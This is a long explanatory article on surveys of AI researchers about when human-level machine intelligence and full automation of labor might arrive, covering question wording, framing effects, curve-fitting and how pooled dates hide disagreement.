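# What surveys of AI researchers can show about when human-level AI will arrive, and how their dates are used

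## What the surveys ask and what dates they have produced

In surveys about human-level AI, people who publish AI research estimate when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. The largest series began in 2016, and newspapers, governments and charitable funders quote its results. Its best-known figures come from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that their pooled predictions give a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the pooled predictions reached 50% only in 2116.

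### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), also called the AI Impacts survey. It has carried out four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first three used almost identical questions, so readers can compare their answers across years. Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They reworded many of the questions, including the definition of human-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts therefore says in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of their data is not directly comparable with its own.

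AI Impacts invites people who published a peer-reviewed paper at selected venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and roughly four times as many people answered as in 2022. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of the wider invitation on the opinions they collected. There is no other requirement, so the respondents are working researchers of every rank. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

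AI Impacts pays participants and keeps the invitation vague about the topic to avoid hearing mainly from researchers with strong views on the future of AI. About 15% of those invited respond, according to its *FAQ* on its methods.

To keep the questionnaire short, the survey software assigns each respondent a random subset of the topics, so most questions go to only a fraction of the sample. Most answers are a year, a probability or a point on a scale, such as one from "no concern" to "extreme concern". Besides the timing of human-level AI, the questions cover the causes of past progress, the risks of advanced AI and the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

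Many of the timing questions concern milestones, which are specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a new one by a popular musician. The 2023 survey had 39 milestones, and each respondent was asked about four, so each milestone received about 250 estimates. The survey defined a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents expected some milestones within a few years and others much later. Their pooled estimates reached a 50% chance of feasibility after 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new home, and after 22 years for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

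### Every task and every occupation

The best-known dates come from broader questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A machine does not meet this definition if it needs a person to steer it or correct its mistakes, or if it costs more than the wages it would save. "Every task" includes physical work, but respondents are told to set aside aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

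Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to jobs. It arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that machines without human help can do them better and at lower cost than people can. The two definitions describe nearly the same situation, but in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys the FAOL dates are more than sixty years later than the HLMI dates.

The 2023 survey asked about HLMI directly, but it asked about FAOL only after questions about particular occupations. 1,714 people gave predictions for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when all labor would be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were named most often as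 among the last, 91 times, compared with 77 for jobs in the sciences.

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so respondents estimate the year in which machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. If by 2047 a machine could keep any firm's accounts better and more cheaply than a bookkeeper, the definition would be satisfied for bookkeeping, even if every bookkeeper still had a job because of contracts, licensing laws or employers' reluctance to change. The dates are therefore not predictions of mass unemployment. A government that wanted to know when jobs will disappear would also need an estimate of how long a technology takes to spread through the economy once it is possible.

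Respondents to the HLMI question are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," such as a war or catastrophe that halts research. Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and anyone who takes such disruptions seriously should hold a lower unconditional one. For example, if a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed, sees a 10% chance of a major disruption before then, and thinks a disruption would delay HLMI past 2047, her overall probability for 2047 is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The FAOL question has no such condition, so answers to it should already allow for these disruptions.

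### From a respondent's answers to a headline date

AI Impacts asks for dates in two formats, with half of the respondents getting each format throughout. In the fixed-probability format, respondents say in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-year format, they say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For example, someone who answers 10, 30 and 70 years in the first format should answer about 10%, 31% and 77% in the second. In practice, answers in the fixed-year format tend to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

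Either way, a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a time with a probability. The analysts then draw a smooth curve through or near the three points to estimate the probability for every other year. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine its shape and its scale. For the invented respondent a good fit is

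F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) e^(−t/18),

where t is the number of years from the survey and F(t) the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. The formula gives 10.7% at 10 years, 49.6% at 30 and 90.0% at 70, close to the 10%, 50% and 90% in the answers. It also yields the 31% at 20 years and the 77% at 50 that the same person should have reported in the other format. With only two numbers to adjust and three answers to match, the fit is usually approximate. And since every gamma curve approaches 100% in the end, the method has no place for a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never come.

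For each future year, the analysts then average the probabilities that the respondents' curves assign to arrival by that year. The result is the aggregate forecast, a single curve for the whole sample. The year in which it crosses 50% is the headline date, and the year in which it crosses 10% is the early date that often appears beside it. Writers commonly call the headline date the survey's median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes 2047 as "a median estimate". The headline date is the median of the averaged curve, which can differ from the middle respondent's answer. An average of 50% can come from a sample that agrees on 50% or from one split evenly between 10% and 90%.

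### The dates so far

The table gives the pooled dates from the five surveys. The 2016 results were originally intervals of 45 years to a 50% chance of HLMI and 122 years to a 50% chance of FAOL. The table shows them as calendar years.

| Survey | Answers given | Results published | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | 2018 (journal article) | 352 | 50% by 2061 | 50% by 2138 |
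| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2022 | 296 | 50% by about 2060 (reworded definition) | – |
| AI Impacts 2022 | June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 738 | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2164 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 (preprint) | 2,778 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts 2024 | 2024 | 2026 | 1,580 | no year in the announcement | no year in the announcement |

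AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the 2024 survey with the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The phrase suggests that expected dates have moved closer again, but the announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so the latest dates in the table are those from October 2023.

The headline date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The date looks stable over the first six years partly because it is given as a calendar year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave it as 2059, only two years earlier than the previous survey's 2061. But the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, and then to 24 in 2023. Grace and colleagues have since revised the 2022 date to 2060 after making small changes to their code and cleaning the data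 more carefully, so a one-year difference between surveys is too small to be meaningful.

The FAOL dates have moved less regularly. They went from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, 26 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed, and then came forward 48 years to 2116 in 2023. Grace and colleagues tested whether the last shift could be due to chance in who answered. Among respondents given the fixed-probability format, they found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0052), which means that a gap this large would rarely appear by chance if opinion had stayed the same. The 10% FAOL date is later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, although the 50% date is earlier. This may be partly because seven of the years over which the 2016 respondents had spread their probabilities had passed by 2023.

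Predictions for specific milestones shifted far less. For the 32 tasks that appear in both the 2022 and the 2023 survey, the 50% date came forward by one year on average; 21 tasks moved earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were already expected soon, which left little room for a large change. Still, HLMI moved by 13 years and FAOL by 48 between the same two surveys, so the quoted dates are much more volatile than the milestone dates.

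Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google and Anthropic released chatbots, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Anyone who quotes a survey's dates therefore needs to know when the respondents answered, and the year of publication can be a poor guide. AI Impacts put the first results of its 2022 survey online that same summer, and a preprint of the 2023 survey followed within about three months of the fieldwork. But the journal article on the 2016 survey appeared two years after the fieldwork, Zhang and colleagues published three years after theirs, and the 2024 survey took about two years. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for something more recent than the 2023 survey, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results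 "should be out soon"; they came out in 2026.

In December 2026, the answers to the first survey are ten years old, those to Zhang and colleagues' survey are seven, and those to the 2022 survey are a little over four. The 2047 date comes from answers given three years and two months ago, and even the newest survey's answers are about two years old. A reader of the 2023 survey could have concluded that HLMI was 24 years away. The same date is now 21 years away, but the last two changes in the HLMI date give little reason to assume that the respondents have not changed their minds.

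### A forecast of the world or a report of belief

A planner may take a sentence such as "AI researchers expect a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" as evidence that the chance really is about 50%, while a sociologist may take it as a record of what the surveyed researchers believed in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists among the strengths of surveys that they "capture the beliefs of domain experts". This is a strength of surveys as records of belief, and it supports the forecast only if the experts' knowledge of AI makes their beliefs about its future accurate.

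The survey results can be wrong as a report of what researchers believe but right as a forecast, or the reverse. If HLMI arrives in 2030, the report is still true, because the researchers did believe what they said. If the respondents were untypical of their field, or many of them misread the definition, the report would be wrong even if HLMI arrived exactly when the curve indicated. Judging the report requires knowing who answered and how they understood the wording.Евidence for the forecast has to come from elsewhere, such as how earlier predictions by similar people turned out. A single forecast date is hard to check, because arrival in either 2035 or 2060 would be compatible with a 50% chance by 2047.

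Grace and colleagues write that their respondents' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They point out that the respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical matters that affect how AI develops. Grace and colleagues still treat the predictions as one useful piece of evidence, alongside trend extrapolation and economic models.

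The confidence interval around the aggregate forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents. The larger sample let Grace and colleagues measure the average opinion more precisely, but the opinions themselves had not converged. A reader can easily mistake the narrower interval for growing certainty about when HLMI will come. Even if a survey reached every AI researcher in the world and measured their average opinion exactly, the accuracy of the forecast would still depend on how well those researchers can judge the future of their field.

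## How the wording of a question moves the date

The 2047 and 2116 dates come from different people. In October 2023, the software for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned some participants to estimate when HLMI would arrive and others to estimate when FAOL would. The two groups should therefore have held much the same range of opinions about AI, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the questions. This makes the survey an experiment on wording as well. The group asked about every task gave a pooled 50% date 69 years earlier than the group asked about every occupation.

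Such a difference is called a framing effect when the two questions are about the same event, or nearly the same one. The gap was even larger in the 2016 and 2022 surveys than in the 2023 survey.

| AI Impacts survey | HLMI answers | FAOL answers | FAOL later at 10% by | FAOL later at 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 97 | 11 years | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 202 | 21 years | 104 years |
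| 2023 | 1,714 | 774 | 10 years | 69 years |

The gap is already present in the answers before curve-fitting. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians before fitting. Among respondents who named a year, the median wait for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that more flexible curves changed the pooled results only slightly.

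### Why the two dates conflict

Suppose that in some future year machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A bookkeeper's job consists of tasks such as recording invoices, reconciling accounts and answering clients' questions. Machines that can do every task can do all of these, so they can do the bookkeeper's job. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so once HLMI exists, FAOL exists too. FAOL could come earlier, because some tasks may belong to no occupation, but it could not come later. For any year t, then,

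P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The curve for full automation of labor (FAOL) should never be below the curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but in the survey results it reaches 50% decades later. AI Impacts noted in 2016 that HLMI "is logically required to be after full automation of labor".

No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But if every researcher's probability for FAOL were at least as high as their probability for HLMI, the average for FAOL would also be at least as high, and two large random groups would show this apart from small sampling errors. The groups showed the opposite, so many researchers must either hold conflicting beliefs or have understood at least one question differently from its written definition. The survey cannot show whether researchers who saw both questions together would have given an earlier date for FAOL, given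 a later date for HLMI, or insisted that the two were different.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious about the connection. They write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and they allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. But even a loose connection is hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years.

The surveys' answers about extinction conflict in a similar way. In 2022, AI Impacts asked 149 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked 162 others how likely this was to happen through human inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways it could happen, so it cannot be more probable, but the median answer was 10%. AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of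 judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. The medians were again 5% and 10% in 2023, when the groups were much larger (1,321 and 661 people), which makes noise a less likely explanation.

### The job of an AI researcher

Respondents' forecasts about their own profession also conflict with their forecasts of HLMI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. It also reports a 25% chance of HLMI in the early 2030s. HLMI means machines that can do every task, including an AI researcher's, so the first probability should be at least as high as the second.

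Grace and colleagues do not state either percentage in the text of their article, but the HLMI figure can be checked against the dates they do give. The simple waiting-time curve 1 − 2^(−t/24), where t is years since 2023, gives 50% at 24 years, 11% at 4 years (close to the published 10% by 2027) and 25% at 10 years, in 2033. The 5% figure is harder to confirm. 80,000 Hours adds that the median was 10% by 2043. Since 2033 and 2043 are exactly 10 and 20 years after the survey, both figures probably come from the direct answers of people given the fixed-year format, who would be about half of the occupations group. A chart in the article places the 50% dates for both surgeons and AI researchers after the date for HLMI, which supports the direction of the conflict.

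Comparing the 5% with the 25% exaggerates the conflict, however. The 25% is a point on an averaged curve that combines both question formats, whereas the 5% is a median and probably comes from the format that produces later dates. The 2016 medians allow a fairer comparison because they are the same statistic for every question and keep the two formats separate.

| Median answers in 2016 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
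|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (within 40 years) |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |

The conflict remains under both wordings, with HLMI expected before an automated AI researcher. Respondents who named years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of an automated AI researcher within 50. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 10%, and the chance of an automated AI researcher in that time at 1%.

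### Asking for a year or for a probability

HLMI and FAOL are defined differently, so a respondent could argue that they are different events, but the two answer formats use the same definition. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 875 people who named years for HLMI gave a pooled 50% date of 2040, 17 years away. The 837 people who gave probabilities for fixed years gave a pooled date of 2057, 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 depends on weighting the formats equally. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

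In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. The last period in the HLMI question was meant to be 50 years, but a typing error in 2016 made it 40, and AI Impacts kept the error in later surveys so that the answers would remain comparable. AI Impacts had seen the same tendency in earlier trials with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it is not unique to AI researchers.

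The effect is much larger for events that seem remote. Both formats gave a 50% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job within 10 years. For surgeons, the 50% point was 30 years in one format and 50 in the other. For the job of AI researcher, respondents who named years expected a 50% chance after 50 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% over the same period. One possible reason is that naming a year for a 10% chance requires imagining the event becoming possible, while someone asked for a probability can simply enter zero. At least half of those asked for the chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 10 years entered zero.

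### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI. They and 80,000 Hours suggest several explanations, and the survey results give some evidence about each.

Part of the gap could come from the HLMI question's condition that science continues undisturbed, if the FAOL group expected wars or other catastrophes to delay research. Let p be the probability that science continues undisturbed until 2037. The HLMI forecast for that year is above 25% if there is no disruption, so the overall chance of HLMI by then is at least 0.25p. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%. For FAOL to be at least as likely as HLMI, 0.25p must be no more than 0.10, so p must be no more than 0.4. The average respondent would therefore have to see at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years. AI Impacts did not ask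 about this, but that would be an extreme view for a whole field to hold, so the condition can explain only a small part of the gap.

Unlike the HLMI group, the FAOL group first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made them think about difficulties that the HLMI group overlooked. The 2016 medians fit this explanation well. Respondents gave 50, 100 and 200 years for the occupation they had just named as among the last to be automated, then 50, 90 and 200 for FAOL in the next question. They seem to have based the FAOL date on the hardest job they could think of. This is a sensible way to answer, although FAOL cannot arrive ten years before one of the occupations it includes.

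However, the order of the questions probably does not explain the whole difference. Before respondents named the occupation they expected to be automated last, they estimated when AI researchers' work could be automated, and that date was already later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts could separate the effect of order from the effect of wording by asking some people about full automation of labor (FAOL) without the earlier questions, but in these surveys FAOL always came at the end of the series.

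Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read about occupations but not tasks, as Grace and colleagues suggest from their experience of testing the questions. If so, respondents should have given manual jobs the late dates. But they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers long before AI researchers, who work mostly at a desk. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they chose computing, mathematics and the sciences most often, well ahead of healthcare (56 answers), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39).

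Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and instead estimated when employers would stop using people. 80,000 Hours imagines them thinking of a world in which AI is better at every task but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood. In that case, they should have named mainly jobs that the public wants a human to do. The most common answer, however, was computing and mathematical jobs, and few customers insist that a human write their software. Some respondents may well have misread the question this way, but the jobs they named do not suggest that most did.

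Taken literally, the definitions should also have made FAOL earlier. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) defined FAOL as the point at which machines "could be built to carry out the task" for any occupation. HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" every task, and it may be possible to build a machine before anyone has built it. The questionnaire file also labels the occupation questions "HLMI via jobs", which shows that its designers meant them as another way to estimate the same date.

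An occupation may also seem to contain more than any list of tasks, such as deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for the result. The 2023 milestones support this explanation. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a published machine learning study within 12 years, and of being able to carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference within 19 years. They put the whole job of an AI researcher much later. It is consistent to expect the paper before the job, but the job's late date conflicts with the 50% date for HLMI, which is only 24 years away even though HLMI covers every task, including all the other parts of the job. The HLMI date falls between those for proving publishable theorems (22 years) and solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27 years). The HLMI group may have pictured difficult but self-contained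 tasks like these, and left out the less definable work that people associate with a job.

Finally, many researchers may have had no settled belief about the date and worked out an answer when they saw the question. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This would also explain the difference between the two formats, which cannot come from misunderstanding "task" or "occupation". Someone who firmly believed there was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 should give compatible answers in either format.

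The results fit best with respondents who had only loose expectations and whose answers depended on what the question brought to mind. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although largely different researchers answered. This could happen even if few of them had an opinion beforehand, because a question that leads most people through the same rough reasoning will produce a similar average each time. The word "occupation" and the questions about particular jobs probably both contributed to the gap, but these surveys cannot show how much each contributed.

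### What the dates can still show

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the 50% date by 69 years, almost three times the 24-year wait for HLMI that the survey is best known for. Even when the definition stays the same, changing the answer format moves the date by 17 years. Grace and colleagues conclude that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite another project in which changing how the question was asked moved the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude.

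Combining the versions does not solve the problem, because the result is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers and changes with the weight given to each. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and obtained a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report together with open-source code, so anyone can try other combinations. The pooled date uses all the answers, and it shows how much the date changes when half of the evidence is left out. When AI Impacts published the HLMI date from its 2022 survey, it warned that the date was probably earlier than an overall estimate would be, because it did not include the FAOL answers.

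A third estimate from the surveys might help to decide between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this is weak evidence, because the projection is for a typical area of research, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest one. Some areas are also methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines might be able to do every task without those methods ever reaching human level.

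Some statements about the level hold under both wordings. Both pooled forecasts give at least a 10% chance that machines could do all human work by 2037. A planner who only needs to know whether the surveyed researchers took that possibility seriously can use this result without choosing between HLMI and FAOL. However, these surveys cannot show whether the 50% date is closer to 20 or to 90 years away.

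Changes between surveys may be more reliable than the dates themselves. If each wording multiplies the wait that researchers would give after careful thought by some fixed factor, every date would be distorted, but the percentage change between two surveys that ask the same question would still be correct. Both wordings should then show the same percentage change. They did between 2022 and 2023, when the wait for HLMI fell by about 35%, as did the wait for FAOL, from 142 years to 93. But between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI fell by 18% while the wait for FAOL rose by 16%, from 122 years to 142. Chance may explain this disagreement, because the FAOL groups in those two surveys were small, with 97 and 202 answers. Still, only the fall between 2022 and 2023 has clear support from both wordings.

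Several other results support that fall. Grace and colleagues compared only people asked in the fixed-probability format, which removes the effect of format, and left out the most extreme answers. The average 50% date for HLMI moved 12.5 years earlier (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the date for FAOL moved 37.5 years earlier (13 to 62). In the fixed-year format, the 2023 wait for HLMI was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Seven of the 32 repeated milestones also showed a statistically significant change, all towards earlier dates, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant changes.

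Reading these changes as changes in belief still requires three assumptions. The first is that the samples are comparable, and the evidence on this is good. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences and those from the added venues differed by about three months in their 50% date for HLMI and by about six years for FAOL, far less than the changes since 2022. The second is that the questions appeared in a similar context, but AI Impacts reports that it changed their order and flow somewhat in 2023. The third and most important is that respondents understood the words the same way in both years. After the release of ChatGPT, researchers may have pictured a different kind of machine when they read "unaided machines", and the survey results can't be used to distinguish such a change from a new judgment about the pace of progress.

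Ranking the milestones requires a weaker assumption, that the question format may make all the dates earlier or later but does not change their order. The 2016 medians for occupations give this some support. The order is truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon, AI researcher and the occupation respondents named as among the last, whether ranked by the year of a 50% chance or by the probability within 20 years. The 39 milestones all use the same definition of feasibility, so their order should be similarly robust when the dates are far apart. With about 250 estimates for each, a difference of a year or so between neighbours means little. The ranking is unreliable when it mixes different kinds of question, as when HLMI is dated earlier than the job of an AI researcher.

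## What one median year hides about disagreement

Researchers who answered the same question in the same format during the same two weeks still gave dates decades apart, a spread that the headline date of 2047 doesn't show. Of those who named years for HLMI in the 2023 survey, about 15% gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 or earlier, no more than 7 years away. Another 15% didn't give it a 50% chance until 2073 or later, at least 50 years away. For FAOL, the corresponding figures were 20 and 200 years.

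### How far apart the answers are

Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts lists the answers before any curve-fitting. About 70% of respondents gave answers between the values in the outer columns of this table, and the rest gave answers at least that extreme.

| Answers in October 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
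| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |
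| Chance of FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Respondents also disagreed about a single ordinary job. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace a retail salesperson by 2043, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

The mean is almost useless for summarising answers like these. The median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years, and four such answers among the 875 people who named years would be enough to produce a mean that high.

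An older survey shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about a less demanding form of machine intelligence that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. The four groups' medians were within ten years of each other, so nearly all the disagreement was within the groups.

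### Three kinds of uncertainty

Calling the survey's dates "uncertain" can mean that a single respondent is unsure, that respondents disagree with each other, or that the pooled result has sampling error. People often confuse these three, although they differ greatly in size.

A respondent's uncertainty is the width of their own forecast. Someone who gave the median answers would put 45 years between the date by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving and the date by which it has a 90% chance. Disagreement is the distance between different respondents' forecasts. The middle 70% of their dates for a 50% chance of HLMI span 43 years. By this rough comparison, respondents differ from one another about as much as a typical respondent is unsure.

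Sampling error, which is how much the pooled result might have changed if chance had brought in other researchers from the same population, is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents. The 837 people who gave probabilities for HLMI put the chance within 20 years at 34.7% on average. Percentages with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 48 points, so the standard error is less than 1.7 points (48 divided by the square root of 837). A second survey of the same size would very probably have produced an average within five points of the first, even though individual answers ranged from almost zero to almost certain.

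Averaging the respondents' curves mixes their own uncertainty with their disagreement. If T is the arrival time according to the pooled curve, then

Var(T) = (average variance of the individual curves) + (variance of the individual expected dates).

Suppose each respondent's curve has a standard deviation of 20 years, and the respondents' expected dates also have a standard deviation of 20 years. The pooled curve then has a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28 years. Researchers who all agreed but were each less sure could produce the same figure, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the pooled curve alone.

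The shaded band in the main charts of Grace and colleagues shows only sampling error, but Adamczewski worries that casual readers may take it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of individual respondents' curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he recommends shading only the middle half of the curves.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from unstable opinions. Adamczewski concedes that, because answers depend so strongly on wording, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Differences in wording or format cannot explain the ranges in the table above, which come from people who saw the same wording and format. But AI Impacts asked each person only once, and some might give quite different dates if asked again a month later. The survey results are not enough to separate this noise from lasting disagreement.

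Few of the researchers seem to see themselves as outliers. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

### How pooling changes the result

Adamczewski tested the curve-fitting and averaging used to turn the answers into the headline date. Some of the gamma curves fit the answers badly. One respondent expected a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1. This could happen because the fitting rule counted an error in probability near 100% the same as an equally large error near 50%.

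A stricter fitting rule and his proprietary curves, which pass through all three points, improved the individual fits. They hardly changed the pooled result, perhaps because most of the original fits were already acceptable.

The method of combining the curves matters more. In an invented example, five respondents give 2030, 2035, 2047, 2080 and 2200 as their 50% dates for HLMI. The median is 2047, but the 2200 answer pulls the mean to about 2078. Their probabilities for arrival by 2035 are 60%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 2%, with a mean of about 29% and a median of 25%.

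Using the mean instead of the median therefore makes HLMI look later when respondents give years, and makes early arrival look more likely when they give probabilities. Years have no upper limit, so one late answer can be centuries away from the rest, but a probability cannot fall below zero. If the last respondent changed 2200 to 3000 and 2% to 0%, neither median would change. The mean year would jump to 2238, while the mean probability would fall only from 29.4% to 29.0%.

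The median also gives the same date whether an analyst applies it to the respondents' years or to their probabilities. The median probability reaches 50% once three of the five respondents have reached 50%, which happens in 2047, the third-earliest of their dates and so the median year.

Averaging probabilities, as AI Impacts does, prevents a few very late answers from dominating the result, but it lets a small group with high early probabilities raise the average considerably. Among the respondents who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within 10 years was 18% and the median was 10%. For FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 2%.

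Adamczewski compared the complete curves for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, and found that the median was below the mean in the early years and above it in the later ones. Using the median therefore makes very early and very late arrival look less likely, but changes the 50% dates little. He rated the effect on the whole curve as high, but had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement.

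The averaged curve for FAOL hides a split. One large group of respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100%. The published 50% date of 2116 falls soon afterwards, so probably few respondents thought the chance by that year was close to 50%. Adamczewski found no comparable split for HLMI.

Some statisticians prefer to combine odds instead of probabilities, by multiplying everyone's odds together and taking the appropriate root. This method is more sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects an ordinary average. In the example it gives 20% for 2035, lower than the mean or the median. But if a single respondent answers 0%, the pooled result is also 0%, however confident the others are. Many real respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the method without first changing their answers.

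He recommends reporting two points on the curve, along with the range of opinion. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. His own merged curve for HLMI and FAOL, which uses medians, reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%.

### Whether averaging cancels the errors

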